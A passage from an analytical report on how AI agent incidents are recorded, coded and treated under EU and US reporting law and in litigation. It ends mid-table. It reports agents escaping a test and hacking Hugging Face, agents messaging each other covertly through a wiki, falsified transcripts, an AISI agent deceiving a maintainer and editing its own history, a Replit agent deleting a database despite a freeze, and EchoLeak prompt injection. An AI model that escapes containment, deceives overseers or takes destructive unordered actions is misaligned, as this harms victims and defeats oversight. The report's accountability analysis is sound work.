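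Mylius spot-checked the model's severity ratings and found that about 20 percent differed from a human's by one or two points. He advises treating trends in the data as illustrative. The spot check did not cover the entity or intent labels, so their accuracy is unknown.

### The OECD monitor and its reporting framework

The OECD's monitor is largely automatic. According to the OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, a news service groups articles into events, and language models sort these into incidents, hazards and unrelated events. Another model uses three articles from different outlets to write the summary and fill in details such as harm type, severity and affected groups. The listed details do not include an actor. The words "malfunction and misuse" in the Replit entry are probably generated text, not a coded value that researchers can count reliably.

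The monitor also collects articles for only four days after an event, and the OECD warns that later articles are likely to be recorded as a separate event. OpenAI identified its agents five days after Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion. Unless the monitor's later check for similar events merged the two, the attacker would be unknown in one entry and identified as OpenAI's models in the other.

The people who submit reports could provide better information themselves. *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents* (Perset, Aranda and Rispal, 2025) proposes 29 criteria, seven of them mandatory. One mandatory criterion is how the AI system relates to the incident. The options include "direct cause", "contributing factor" and "human error", as well as legal breaches, a failure to act, and people misusing the system or relying on it too much. The person reporting can choose several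 options and explain each one.

If an agent took an action that nobody ordered, the reporter would code the action as a "direct cause" and could add "human error" for the person who gave the agent too much access. But "direct cause" would also fit a faulty medical scanner, so the reporter has to say in the explanation that nobody ordered the action.

The criteria that cover the system's autonomy, its name and version, and the organisations behind it are all optional. The autonomy criterion records the system's "maximum" level, so all of AISI's runs could get the same value. A single field covers the organisations that "developed and/or deployed" the system, so a reporter should write each one's role next to its name.

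### AIAAIC, and one deletion in seven schemes

AIAAIC is an independent repository of incidents and controversies involving AI, algorithms and automation. In a comparison of databases, *Why We Need to Know More* (2022) lists "Operator(s)" as AIAAIC's entry for the responsible parties. That fits an agent run by one company, such as OpenAI's, but for the Replit deletion an editor would have to name the platform, its user or both. *A Collaborative, Human-Centred Taxonomy of AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Harms* (2024) uses a large repository of incidents to classify what happened to people, but this does not identify who acted.

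The table shows how an editor following each scheme would probably code the Replit deletion.

| Scheme | Probable coding | What only the free text can show |
|---|---|---|
| AIID's own fields | Replit as developer, the agent under implicated systems | That no one is known to have ordered it |
| CSET | Autonomy level 1 or 2 | Whether the user could have stopped it |
| GMF | Unsafe access, as a potential cause | What the agent was trying to do |
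| MIT axes | AI, other intent, after deployment | The part played by the platform's design |
| OECD monitor | An incident with harm to property | Who or what acted |
| OECD framework | Direct cause, possibly with human error | That no one is known to have ordered it |
| AIAAIC | Replit, its user or both as operator | That the agent chose the command |

### The Agent Incident Registry

Kumar and colleagues built the Agent Incident Registry because general databases did not consistently require these details. The registry, whose data they froze on 5 September 2026, covers generative systems as well as robots and vehicles that act on their own.

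To enter the registry, an event needs at least one source that someone has retrieved and a word-for-word quotation that establishes what happened. The curators rated 457 records high-confidence and 30 medium-confidence because those 30 relied on secondary reports. They excluded another 52 leads without a retrievable source from all statistics. A quotation proves only that the source made the claim, which may still be wrong.

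Searches of 17 kinds of source, from vulnerability notices to court records, produced 602 candidates. Software linked possible duplicates by identifiers, shared quotations, vendors, dates and titles, and a curator reviewed every link. Merging 115 duplicates left 487 records. A campaign with thousands of victims and a single deleted database each count as one record.

Each record has one of four causal roles:

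| Role | Meaning | Records | With realised harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent acted | The system itself took the consequential step | 380 | 124 (33%) |
| AI as target | The event exposed or attacked the AI system | 69 | 29 (42%) |
| Human acted on output | A person did something because of what the AI produced | 36 | 31 (86%) |
| Elicitation only | Someone only drew a response out of the model | 2 | 0 |

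The registry codes harm as "realised" only if a real party suffered a consequence. It can code "agent acted" even when an attacker steered the agent, so the label doesn't establish that the agent acted on its own initiative. A separate field records how the event became public, and one of its values, "safety failure", is reserved for events without an adversary. Combining "agent acted" with "safety failure" comes closer to identifying a no-adversary event than anything in the other schemes, but the registry has no core field for the agent's goal.

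### Autonomy in EchoLeak, Replit and Remoteli

The registry has four levels of autonomy: assistant, approval-gated copilot, semi-autonomous and fully autonomous. Kumar and colleagues code the highest level of independent action shown in the event and disregard the product's marketing.

EchoLeak could make Microsoft 365 Copilot leak data without anyone clicking on the attacker's email. But Copilot retrieved the email while responding to a user's request and had no continuing task of its own, so its autonomy level is "assistant". Under the registry's rules, Copilot still acted, because it made the harmful request with no human choice in between. A low level of autonomy therefore doesn't imply that a person took the decisive step.

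Kumar and colleagues cite a paper that calls EchoLeak a "real-world" exploit. But they code the harm as demonstrated, because nobody has documented a customer who lost data.

The Replit agent is semi-autonomous because it worked within a task its user had delegated. The Remoteli bot, from 2022, is fully autonomous because it ran continuously, chose text based on the input it monitored, and posted it without anyone's approval at the time.

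### What doubtful labels do to a result

Kumar and colleagues flagged the causal role as debatable in 113 records. As coded, 124 of the 380 "agent acted" records (33 percent) involve realised harm. Without the debatable records, 100 of 315 do (32 percent). This small difference could easily suggest that the doubtful labels hardly matter.

Leaving out the 65 doubtful records barely changes the share with realised harm, because 24 of them (37 percent) have realised harm, a rate close to that of the rest. But leaving them out doesn't settle how they should have been labelled. The other 48 doubtful records are currently coded under a different role, and some of them might belong under "agent acted".

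To find the lowest possible share, move the 24 harmful doubtful records out, keep the 41 harmless ones, and bring in every harmless record from the other 48. For the highest share, do the reverse. The published range of 27 to 42 percent fits if about 32 of those 48 records involve realised harm:

- lowest: 100 / (315 + 41 + 16) = 100 / 372 ≈ 27%
- highest: (100 + 24 + 32) / (315 + 24 + 32) = 156 / 371 ≈ 42%

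The doubtful labels are unlikely to all be wrong in the same direction, so the true share is probably nearer the middle of the range. Collecting more records of the same kind would not narrow the range, because the uncertainty comes from the coding rule. Anyone who publishes the 33 percent figure should give the range with it.

### Why the autonomy figures do not show that autonomy causes harm

Among the 336 records where a generative system acted, the share with realised harm is 8 percent for assistants and for approval-gated copilots, 24 percent for semi-autonomous systems and 54 percent for fully autonomous ones. The table separates events that happened in the field from weaknesses that researchers found and reported, so these percentages don't necessarily measure how dangerous autonomy is.

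| Records with realised harm | Assistant | Approval-gated | Semi-autonomous | Fully autonomous |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 7 of 83 | 2 of 25 | 40 of 169 | 32 of 59 |
| Attacks in the wild and safety failures | 6 of 7 | 2 of 2 | 40 of 52 | 30 of 33 |
| Reported vulnerabilities and research demonstrations | 1 of 76 | 0 of 23 | 0 of 117 | 2 of 26 |

At every level of autonomy, field events nearly always involve harm and researchers' findings almost never do, but the mix of the two varies by level. Field events make up 8 percent of the records for each of the two lower levels, 31 percent for semi-autonomous systems and 56 percent for fully autonomous ones. The share of records involving harm follows a similar pattern. When Kumar and colleagues gave every level in the full catalogue the same mix, the harm shares became 42, 41, 34 and 45 percent.

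This does not show that autonomy is harmless. More autonomous systems may get into the news because they do more damage. If so, adjusting for the mix would hide part of the effect. Measuring the risk would require knowing how many agents of each kind ran without incident, which the registry does not include.

A single publisher can also change the results. One security researcher's website supplied 75 of the 336 records, none of which involved realised harm. Without them, the overall share of records with realised harm rises from 24 to 31 percent.

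### Failures without an adversary, and missing safeguards

An agent acted in 82 of the registry's 92 no-adversary failures, and 77 of those involved realised harm. Robots, vehicles and similar systems accounted for 44 of the 82, and generative systems for the other 38. The failures include destructive commands and posts that nobody had asked for.

Tests that rely on attackers would miss all the failures that happen without one, such as the Replit deletion. In all 1,054 cases of InjecAgent, a widely used type of security test for agents, an attacker has planted an instruction in what a tool returns. To cover failures like the Replit deletion, a tester would have to vary things like the workload, permissions and system state without an attacker.

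The records contain much less information about what could have prevented the harm. The registry's website, Agent Incident Registry (2026), lists the presence and outcome of safeguards among the fields coded on every record, but in 390 of the 487 records (80 percent), the sources do not establish what happened to any safeguard. The registry rightly codes these as unknown, because a journalist may not have mentioned an approval step. The tools the agent could use are unknown in all 487 records.

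### Who checked the labels

One curator made or settled the first labels, and a second person who could see those labels reviewed every record. This kind of review can catch careless errors, but people tend to accept a plausible label that is already there, so Kumar and colleagues publish no agreement statistics.

They also disclose that their employer sells security products for agents, which could influence what they collect and how they code it. Such a company benefits if agents look dangerous. There is no sign that this distorted the labels, and the registry's warnings against using its counts as failure rates go against that interest. They planned a correction process independent of the employer, but it was not running when they froze the data. Until it is running, anyone who relies on a record should check the quotation against its source.

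### How often coders agree

Researchers who have two people label the same incidents independently often report Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance:

κ = (Pₒ − Pₑ) / (1 − Pₑ)

Pₒ is the share of cases on which the coders agree, and Pₑ is the share on which they would agree by chance. If two coders agree on 80 percent of cases and would agree on 50 percent by chance, kappa is 0.3 / 0.5 = 0.6.

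Coders tend to agree when they have good information and a narrow question. In *Enhancing reliability in AI inference services* (2025), engineers used a rulebook to sort 156 breakdowns of AI services into four kinds of cause, and a check of 31 incidents gave a kappa of 0.89. Outsiders agree less about causes. In *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026), two coders labelled 150 of 1,331 incidents involving children, and their agreement was acceptable on the type of harm but only moderate on how the system had failed.

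Coders can also disagree about what to count. For *Agents of Chaos* (2026), a survey of attacks on agents, one coder identified 280 attacks and the other 251, but only 164 were the same. On those 164, kappa was 0.75 for the main class and 0.37 for the part of the system that a safeguard should protect. On another field, kappa was close to zero even though the coders agreed 99 percent of the time, because nearly every record had the same value. The same could easily happen with a field that records whether an AI agent was involved, if nearly every incident in the database involves one.

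Language models have a mixed record as coders. Bieringer and colleagues had ChatGPT apply their security taxonomy and measured the overlap between sets of labels, where 1 is a perfect match. Three human coders averaged 0.71 with each other, while ChatGPT scored only about 0.55 with them. In *When AI Fails, What's Next?* (2026), which classifies how organisations respond to incidents, a model agreed with each of two annotators (kappa 0.84 and 0.88) more than the annotators agreed with each other (0.76). The annotators' agreement was only 0.17 on one rare category, so high overall agreement can hide low agreement on individual categories.

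None of these figures measures agreement on whether an agent acted or whether anyone intended the result. CSET's work might be a starting point, because two annotators independently coded the autonomy level of each incident and the AI Incident Database has a separate page for *CSETv1 Annotator 1*. A more direct test would be to have two people who have not seen the existing labels label the registry's 113 debatable records.

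## Legal records: required reports, liability and evidence

Unlike a coding mistake in a public database, which distorts statistics, a mistake in a report to a regulator can lead to a fine, and opposing lawyers may quote it years later. Most laws that require these reports apply only after harm has occurred, and a company can usually comply without describing what its AI agent decided. A court may then have to rely partly on the same reports to determine who is liable for the agent's decision.

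### Article 73 of the EU AI Act

Article 73 requires providers of high-risk AI systems to report serious incidents to the authorities. The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) describes the aims as early warning of harmful patterns and clear accountability for providers. Under the Act's definition, as the law firm DLA Piper (2025) quotes it, an incident or malfunction is serious if it directly or indirectly leads to one of these results:

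- a person's death or serious harm to their health
- a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of duties under EU law that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

The provider has 15 days to report an incident after becoming aware of it, according to the law firm Latham & Watkins. The limit is 10 days if someone may have died, and 2 days for widespread infringements or a serious disruption of critical infrastructure. The provider can send an incomplete report first and add to it later. It must then investigate, and must tell the authorities before changing the system in any way that could affect the analysis. After a deletion, most engineers would want to restrict the agent's permissions the same day, but they should save the old configuration first.

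Pustozerova and colleagues point out that a compromise does not trigger this duty unless it leads to harm. An attacker could control an agent for months through instructions planted in its memory, and the provider would not have to report it under Article 73 until one of the listed harms occurred. EchoLeak, which has no documented victims, would probably not be reportable for the same reason, and neither would a destructive command that a permission check blocked. Even the Replit deletion might not qualify, since a general coding agent is not normally a high-risk system and Lemkin recovered the data. Under the OECD's definitions, all of these events would be incidents or hazards.

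In the report, the provider has to address whether its system caused the harm, or probably did. It can do this without establishing whether the agent misread an instruction or worked around it.

It is less clear how much of this already applies. Pustozerova and colleagues say Article 73 applies from 2 August 2026, but the Digital Omnibus, which amended the Act in 2026, postponed the requirements for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028. If they are right, a provider may have to report an incident before the Act requires it to keep the logs that would explain the incident. A provider could argue, however, that it has no high-risk system to report on until the postponed rules apply. A company that made both the system and the general-purpose model inside it reports to the Commission's AI Office instead of a national authority.

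### Article 55 and the code of practice

Article 55 covers general-purpose models with systemic risk, in practice the most capable ones. Their providers must report relevant information about serious incidents, and possible corrective measures, "without undue delay". *When an AI agent escapes the sandbox* (2026), by the law firm HSF Kramer, notes that this duty falls on the model's provider, whereas most incident rules bind only the organisation that suffered the harm.

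A voluntary code of practice sets reporting deadlines in days, which the article does not. The code, which covers serious incidents in Commitment 9, allows five days for cybersecurity breaches and 15 days for serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment. According to Tech Policy Press' *Brussels gains new AI Act enforcement powers as autonomous AI tests regulators*, the signatories include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI, but Meta has not signed.

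Commitment 9 comes closest to covering an agent's choices. It calls for an account of the chain of events and a root-cause analysis that describes the model's outputs, the inputs that led to them and any safeguards that failed. A provider could include the points where the agent had alternatives in that analysis, but it doesn't have to label them as choices.

OpenAI has already filed one report with the Commission. For two months, its agents had used a dormant German-language wiki to pass messages to one another, in roughly 18,000 posts. The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* notes that nothing was stolen and nobody has demonstrated measurable harm, so it is unclear which deadline applied, if any. Thomas Regnier, a Commission spokesperson, confirmed the report but would not give its date. Outside researchers had found the agents, which exposes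 another weakness in the system, since it depends on providers noticing incidents first.

A reporting deadline depends on when the reporting period starts as well as on its length. On 5 July, OpenAI found that agents had taken administrator control of its internal package service. If that was a reportable breach under the code, the five-day deadline would have been 10 July, a day before the agents began compromising Hugging Face. If the period started on 20 July, when OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among its agents' files, the deadline was 25 July. An incident record should therefore list what the company knew on each date, instead of giving a single "date of discovery".

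### The dispute over escapes from testing

The Act exempts research, testing and development of models that are not yet on the market or in service. MLex (2026) reports that the exemption does not cover real-world testing, and that it is unclear how it applies when a model escapes from a supposedly contained test. Küsters concludes in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident* that the intrusion probably falls outside the Act's reporting rules.

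Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) summarises a Euronews report on whether the EU AI Act applies when an agent escapes during testing. Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, argues that the Act clearly does not cover development and testing, and calls it "a bit of a stretch" to say that an escaped agent has been put into service. An unnamed Commission official agrees that the Commission won't enforce the Act during testing, but argues that it can once a model escapes and affects the EU market, where Hugging Face has customers.

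Scannell's reading of the wording is the better one for an unreleased model. The drafters of the exclusion for real-world testing probably had planned trials in mind. But the exemption is much weaker for a model already on sale at the time of the test, because it covers only models that are not on the market. A record should therefore give each model's release status on the day of the event. For the Hugging Face intrusion, "an OpenAI model" is too vague, because one of the two models involved was an unreleased research model.

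In October 2026 the European Commission's AI Office sent OpenAI and Anthropic requests for information. It asked, among other things, whether models run in environments they cannot break out of, according to Constantin (2026) in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*. Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, cites a Bloomberg report of 4 December that the Commission is preparing formal investigations of both companies, and that these could open in December or slip to January. The Commission has publicly confirmed only that it is assessing the companies' replies.

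Bloomberg's sources suggested that the incidents could count as a failure to assess risk during internal research. The dispute would then be about what the companies should have foreseen, rather than late reports. The fine could be up to 3 percent of yearly sales. Elisabetta Righini, a partner at Sidley Austin, told The Next Web that giving misleading answers is "finable on its own". A careless statement about an agent's motives could therefore lead to a fine even if the exemption protects the test.

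### California, New York and the question of deception

California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 require developers of frontier models, the most advanced general-purpose models, to report "critical safety incidents". The three laws define the term identically, in four categories, according to *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026). Three of the categories require actual harm, ranging from bodily injury to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage.

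The remaining category does not require an injury, and it is the only trigger in these laws that depends on how the model behaved. It covers a model that "uses deceptive techniques against the frontier developer to subvert the controls or ...". The deception must occur outside a test designed to elicit it and must demonstrate "materially increased catastrophic risk".

Arnold and Llerena doubt that the Hugging Face intrusion meets all of the conditions:

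| Condition | Arnold and Llerena's assessment in July | What later evidence adds |
|---|---|---|
| Deception against the developer | Uncertain, because nobody had reported whether the agents hid their methods | Redwood Research found that agents had falsified parts of about 7 percent of the transcripts it examined |
| Outside a test designed to elicit it | Arguably met, because the test was for hacking skill and not for deceiving OpenAI | Nothing that changes this |
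| Materially increased catastrophic risk | Hardest to meet, with limited financial harm and no injuries | A longer list of incidents, but still no mass harm |

The falsified transcripts strengthen the case for deception, though misleading a test's scorer is not quite the same as subverting a company's controls. The worst AISI run would be harder to fit under the statute, because the agent deceived a software maintainer and the statute refers to deception against the developer.

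Arnold and Llerena object that a developer often can't tell whether a model deceived it until somebody investigates, and the report was supposed to prompt that investigation. They would require reports of unexpected behaviour, dangerous capabilities and failed safeguards before anyone is harmed. Their criticism is convincing because a developer that looks less closely at its agents will find less deception and so have less to report.

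California's law took effect on 1 January 2026. A developer has 15 days to report an incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services, and 24 hours to alert an authority if there is imminent risk of death or serious injury. The report must give the date, the reason the event qualifies, a short description, and whether the event involved internal use of the model. New York's version applies from 1 January 2027 and allows 72 hours. A developer can comply with either law in a few lines. Only a developer reporting under the deception category has to describe the model's behaviour in any depth, because it must explain why the event qualifies.

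Such a report leaves out most of the details that Arnold and Llerena think governments need. These include how hard it was to get out of the test environment, what prompts and incentives the models had, how the models differed from the public versions, and whether anything similar had happened before.

### What the victim has to report

An organisation attacked by an AI agent has its own reporting deadlines. The GDPR, the EU's data protection law, defines a personal data breach as a security failure that leads to the accidental or unlawful loss, alteration or disclosure of personal data. HSF Kramer stresses that this definition has never required a human perpetrator. NIS2, an EU cybersecurity law for important sectors, also applies whether a person or an agent caused the incident.

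| Duty | Who reports | Trigger | Deadline | What it requires about the agent's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Article 73 | Provider of a high-risk system | Listed harm | 15, 10 or 2 days | Nothing beyond the causal link |
| Article 55 with the code | Provider of a model with systemic risk | Serious incident | 5 days for cyber breaches, 15 for most serious harm | The outputs that led to it, and their causes |
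| SB 53 | Frontier developer | Listed harm or dangerous deception | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are at risk | Nothing, unless deception is the reason for reporting |
| RAISE Act, from 2027 | Frontier developer | The same | 72 hours | The same |
| GDPR | Organisation in charge of the personal data | Personal data breach | 72 hours where feasible | Nothing |
| NIS2 | Organisation in a covered sector | Significant incident | 24 hours, 72 hours and one month, for successive reports | Nothing |

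A victim can therefore file on time and list the attacker as unknown. Hugging Face described its attacker as unknown in its public disclosure. A victim should not guess, because a wrong entry does more damage than a blank one and the GDPR allows it to supply information in phases.

### Computer crime when nobody ordered the access

Most computer-crime laws require a person to have acted with intent. HSF Kramer analyses the UK's Computer Misuse Act 1990, where section 1 makes it an offence to cause a computer to perform a function with intent to gain access to a program or data, knowing that the access is unauthorised. In the Hugging Face case, OpenAI's staff intended the agents to attack test targets, but nobody has identified anyone there who intended them to enter Hugging Face.

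Section 3 looks more promising for a prosecutor, because it covers recklessness and because "doing an act" includes "causing an act to be done", but it does not clearly cover an operator who thought that an agent might break out and ran it anyway. HSF Kramer reads the recklessness as applying to the damage an act may cause, and the person must still know that they are doing something unauthorised to a computer. The operator in this example was reckless about whether the act would happen at all.

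The main US federal offences of damaging a computer have a similar gap, since each requires a deliberate first step. Even if resampling showed beyond doubt that an agent recognised a real company and continued, a prosecutor would still have to prove that a person had the required state of mind. The law firm Lowenstein Sandler, more cautiously, thinks an agent's awareness may affect how investigators judge foreseeability and supervision, but that it "does not by itself resolve any legal intent standard".

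If an employee breaks into a rival's network in the course of their job, the employee is the one with the intent, and the employer may be liable even if it knew nothing about the break-in. According to HSF Kramer, it is untested whether courts will treat an AI agent the same way.

A company can plausibly say that it did not expect its agents' first escape, but that claim becomes harder to believe after several alerts. The dates of OpenAI's earlier alerts may therefore matter more in court than anything its agents wrote.

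### When a program's act counts as its user's act

Contract law has already settled part of this problem. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a 1999 model law that nearly all US states have adopted, defines an electronic agent as a program or other automated means that acts "without review or action by an individual". Two such agents can form a contract even if nobody was aware of what they did or of the terms. If a company's AI purchasing agent orders 500 chairs overnight, the company can't escape the order merely by showing that no employee knew about it.

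The drafters' official comment describes a program as a tool whose user is generally responsible for the results. It also raises the possibility that artificial intelligence might one day let programs act autonomously, and leaves courts to interpret the definition accordingly. The federal E-SIGN Act accepts contracts made by electronic agents as long as the agent's action is "legally attributable to the person to be bound", which leaves the difficult cases unresolved.

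In the AISI incident, an agent opened GitHub accounts under invented names. GitHub's terms can be breached only if someone is bound by them. AISI was running the agent, but it had not authorised the accounts, and GitHub did not know whom it was dealing with. When an agent's activity violates a platform's terms, Lowenstein Sandler considers breach of those terms perhaps the most immediate legal claim. The claimant does not have to prove criminal intent, but still has to connect the agent's click to a party.

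Outside contract law, a Canadian tribunal decided a simpler case, *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, in 2024. The airline's chatbot had given a customer wrong information about a refund, and the airline suggested that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. The tribunal rejected this and held the airline liable for the information on its website. The chatbot had only answered a question, so the case is a limited guide to liability when an agent attacks a stranger.

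### California's bar on blaming the AI

California's AB 316, in force since 1 January 2026, bars certain defendants in civil cases from arguing in their defence that an AI system "autonomously caused the harm". It applies to anyone who developed, modified or used the AI system that allegedly harmed the plaintiff.

The law removes one defence and creates no liability by itself. A defendant cannot argue that it is not liable because the agent acted on its own, but it can still dispute causation and foreseeability, or argue that someone else shares the blame. Those arguments will often rely on the same facts as the barred defence. For example, a defendant can still argue that nobody could have foreseen that an agent would attack an outside company to get test answers, and a judge may have to decide whether that is merely the barred defence in different words.

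AB 316 also reduces the concern that companies will exaggerate their agents' autonomy in incident records to escape blame, because doing so gains them little in a California civil case. Stating in a record that no person chose the target does not give the operator an excuse in such a case.

### The lawsuits over the Hugging Face intrusion

On 29 September 2026, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), a non-profit, sued OpenAI in San Francisco. According to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026), the complaint relies on a California computer-crime law that covers anyone who "knowingly and without permission" accesses a computer system or causes someone else to access one. The complaint also cites AB 316 to preempt the argument that the agents did the hacking. "OpenAI is responsible for the conduct of its agents," LASST argued, as quoted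 in Lotz's *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack* (2026). OpenAI calls the suit "completely without merit".

The word "knowingly" is the difficult part of LASST's claim. AB 316 stops OpenAI from using the agents' autonomy as a defence, but LASST still has to prove knowledge. It apparently plans to do so by citing earlier warnings. Law360's *OpenAI Knew AI Was Rogue Before Hugging Face, Suit Says* describes an allegation that OpenAI knew hundreds of agents were running out of control without proper safeguards. The case may depend on whether the law requires OpenAI to have known only that agents had left a test environment, or also that they would enter a particular company's servers. AB 316 also refers to harm to the plaintiff, but LASST was not the company that the agents attacked.

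California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, took a different approach on 16 November. His office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* accuses OpenAI of creating a public nuisance and misleading the public about its testing. Neither claim requires proof that anyone at OpenAI wanted the intrusion. The state argues that the attack was "entirely foreseeable" because the test environment was flawed and OpenAI knew the models were dangerous. It dismisses talk of rogue AI as "science fiction fantasies".

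Stanciuc (2026), in *California sues OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack by its AI agents*, reports that the state wants an injunction, the surrender of profits and $2,500 for each violation. According to the complaint, OpenAI told the attorney general's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times in testing. The state calls the misleading statements unfair competition, so the number of violations may depend on how many statements there were, or how many people they reached. If each loss of control counted instead, 80 violations would come to only $200,000. OpenAI objects that the suit singles it out over a problem every major laboratory faces.

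Official documents do not agree on who acted. The California complaint calls the event "OpenAI's attack on Hugging Face", but also describes agents launching it. In *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*, which announces a demand by 15 states, the Pennsylvania Attorney General's Office writes that "the model" allegedly gained unauthorised access. The announcement also describes OpenAI as "releasing" an experimental model in July, whereas OpenAI describes the more capable of its two models as unreleased. Under the EU exemption, the Act's application could depend on whether the model was released.

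### Getting an agent's log into evidence

A party that offers a log as evidence in US federal court has to show that the log is what the party claims it is. Under Rule 901 of the Federal Rules of Evidence, a witness can describe the system that produced the log and show that it gives accurate results. Rule 902 lets a qualified person certify this in writing, and also certify a copy through its digital fingerprint. A log in which each entry includes the fingerprint of the previous one is therefore easier to defend than an ordinary text file.

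Authenticating a log does not show that it is complete. Lowenstein Sandler points to the agent in the AISI incident that edited its public history after someone exposed its code. A copy of that history may be an authentic copy of what GitHub displayed and still mislead a court about what happened. The firm advises organisations to ask whether an agent needs write access to systems that may later hold evidence, and which records will still exist after 90 days.

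The three organisations' reasoning records also differ in quality. According to Lowenstein Sandler's comparison, Anthropic had full reasoning traces from its own incidents, while AISI had summaries that it warned might be less faithful. Opposing counsel could easily challenge a lawyer who presents such a summary as the agent's reasoning.

Hearsay rules probably wouldn't keep an AI agent's reasoning trace out of evidence. They restrict the use of out-of-court statements by people, and US courts have generally not applied them to output that a machine generates by itself, though most of the cases concern simpler output, such as map coordinates. But the other side can't cross-examine a trace, which is a good reason to give it less weight than a witness's testimony.

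Early in its run, Mythos 5 recorded in its trace a sign that it had reached the real internet. Nobody at Anthropic was reading the trace at the time, so this passage does not show that Anthropic knew of the open connection. It may still support an argument for negligence by helping to show that a warning was available and that better monitoring would have caught it.

### Expert evidence and proposed Rule 707

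Expert testimony about why an agent acted must satisfy Federal Rule of Evidence 702, which requires sufficient facts and reliable methods that the expert has applied reliably. In *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1993), the Supreme Court suggested that judges consider whether a method can be tested, whether it has been peer reviewed, how often it produces errors, what standards control its use, and how widely specialists accept it.

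Resampling does fairly well on testability, because its result can contradict the expert's explanation. But its error rate for establishing an agent's beliefs is unknown, and there are no agreed standards for editing a log. If the developer has withdrawn the model or gives access only to its own expert, the other side cannot repeat the test. A judge might reasonably exclude a confident claim about the agent's belief and still admit the rates measured by resampling.

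A party can also offer a program's conclusions without calling an expert. Proposed Rule 707 would require such output to meet Rule 702's standards if it would count as expert testimony had a person given it. Output from simple scientific instruments would be exempt. The federal rules committee published the proposal in August 2025 and took comments until February 2026. The rule is not in force and, under the usual timetable, cannot take effect before 1 December 2027.

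The proposed rule would matter less for raw logs than for AI analysis of them. A list of commands with their times is a record of events, while an AI system's statement that the commands formed one coordinated attack is closer to an expert's opinion. If the rule were in force, it would therefore apply to a party that offered only the reconstruction by Hugging Face's AI agents.

Hugging Face's choice of model may help here. HSF Kramer recounts that commercial AI services blocked the company's first attempts at analysis because their safeguards could not tell an investigator from an attacker. Hugging Face then ran an openly downloadable model on its own servers, so the evidence never left its control. An opposing expert can obtain the same model and repeat the analysis, which is harder with a commercial model because its provider can change or retire it.

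### Candid reports as admissions

Engineers learn most from a report that names every mistake, but the same report can become evidence against the company. Under Federal Rule of Evidence 801, a party's own statement is not hearsay when its opponent offers it. Rule 407 bars a plaintiff from using a later repair to prove negligence, but many courts do not extend that protection to an investigation that explains why the repair was needed.

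Hiring outside investigators through a lawyer may not keep their report from an opponent in court. In 2020 a federal court ordered Capital One to hand over a security firm's report on its data breach, because the bank would have commissioned much the same report for business reasons. A company that needs an incident report for business reasons should assume that an opponent may read it.

According to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, a report is not an admission of wrongdoing under the European Commission's reporting template. That may make providers more willing to report in the EU, but it does not stop a plaintiff in the United States from quoting the facts in the report.

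US aviation law goes further by barring the use of the National Transportation Safety Board's accident reports in civil suits for damages, although courts can generally still admit the investigators' factual findings. This separation suits agent incidents well, because a court could see the commands, times and alerts, while the investigators' judgement about causes would be used only to prevent future accidents. But plaintiffs would have to pay for their own analysis, and the developer may control the model they need for it.

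Saying little also carries risks. Bonta subpoenaed OpenAI in September, and in his complaint he criticises the company for returning mostly public information, blog posts and redacted documents. Johnson (2026), in *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree*, describes this criticism as an accusation of stonewalling. HSF Kramer expects future disputes to centre on the record of which safeguards were in place and why, so a company with no such record may struggle to defend even a sensible decision.

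### One sentence, two readers

OpenAI has said that it became aware of the problem only after Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion. That account supports both an engineer's reading, that monitoring failed and needs repair, and the reading in California's complaint, that the company's safety infrastructure had "alarming gaps".

The sentence also combines two discoveries. OpenAI could have read about the attack on 16 July without knowing whose agents were behind it, and its staff found the connecting evidence only on 20 July. Dating each discovery separately gives engineers a more useful timeline and makes it harder for opposing counsel to allege that the company changed its story.

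Word choice adds to the difficulty. In an invented example, a coding agent deletes a live database and its operator writes, "The agent ignored the freeze because we never enforced it, although we had known about the risk since March."

| Phrase | What an engineer takes from it | What opposing counsel takes from it |
|---|---|---|
| "The agent ignored the freeze" | The instruction did not prevent the command | The company's own product knowingly disobeyed its customer |
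| "we never enforced it" | A technical lock is missing | The company promised a protection that did not exist |
| "we had known about the risk since March" | There is an old ticket to reopen | The company knew of the danger and did nothing for months |

The engineer who wrote this may have meant only that somebody had suggested a lock in March. A better version would read: "On 3 March an engineer proposed a technical lock for code freezes. The team had not built it by 9 June, when the agent deleted the database. The freeze was an instruction in the agent's prompt. The log does not show whether the agent took that instruction into account."

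The new version is still bad for the company because it includes the March proposal, but the proposal is a fact, and the other side would probably find the ticket anyway. The new version leaves out the claims that the agent knowingly disobeyed and that the whole company understood the danger. It also gives the engineer more information, including the date of the proposal and the exact form of the freeze. A lawyer reviewing the draft can fairly remove "ignored", but removing the March proposal would make the report misleading and leave the next team without the fact it most needs.

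## A report form with fields for agents, filled in

A form with separate fields for facts, the agent's words and the investigator's inferences makes them easier to keep apart. Pustozerova and colleagues found no security reporting standard for agents. They published a detailed list of reporting elements for agents in September 2026. Other proposals since 2024 each cover only part of what a record needs.

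### Seventeen elements for describing an agent

Two editors, Anastasia Pustozerova and Kathrin Grosse, developed the 17 elements by comparing agents with other AI systems and combining the result with input from 23 experts. The experts commented on their own fields, and the editors caution that authorship does not mean endorsing every part of the paper, so the elements do not necessarily represent a consensus. The editors call the scheme preliminary and do not report trying it on a real incident.

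| Group | Element | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
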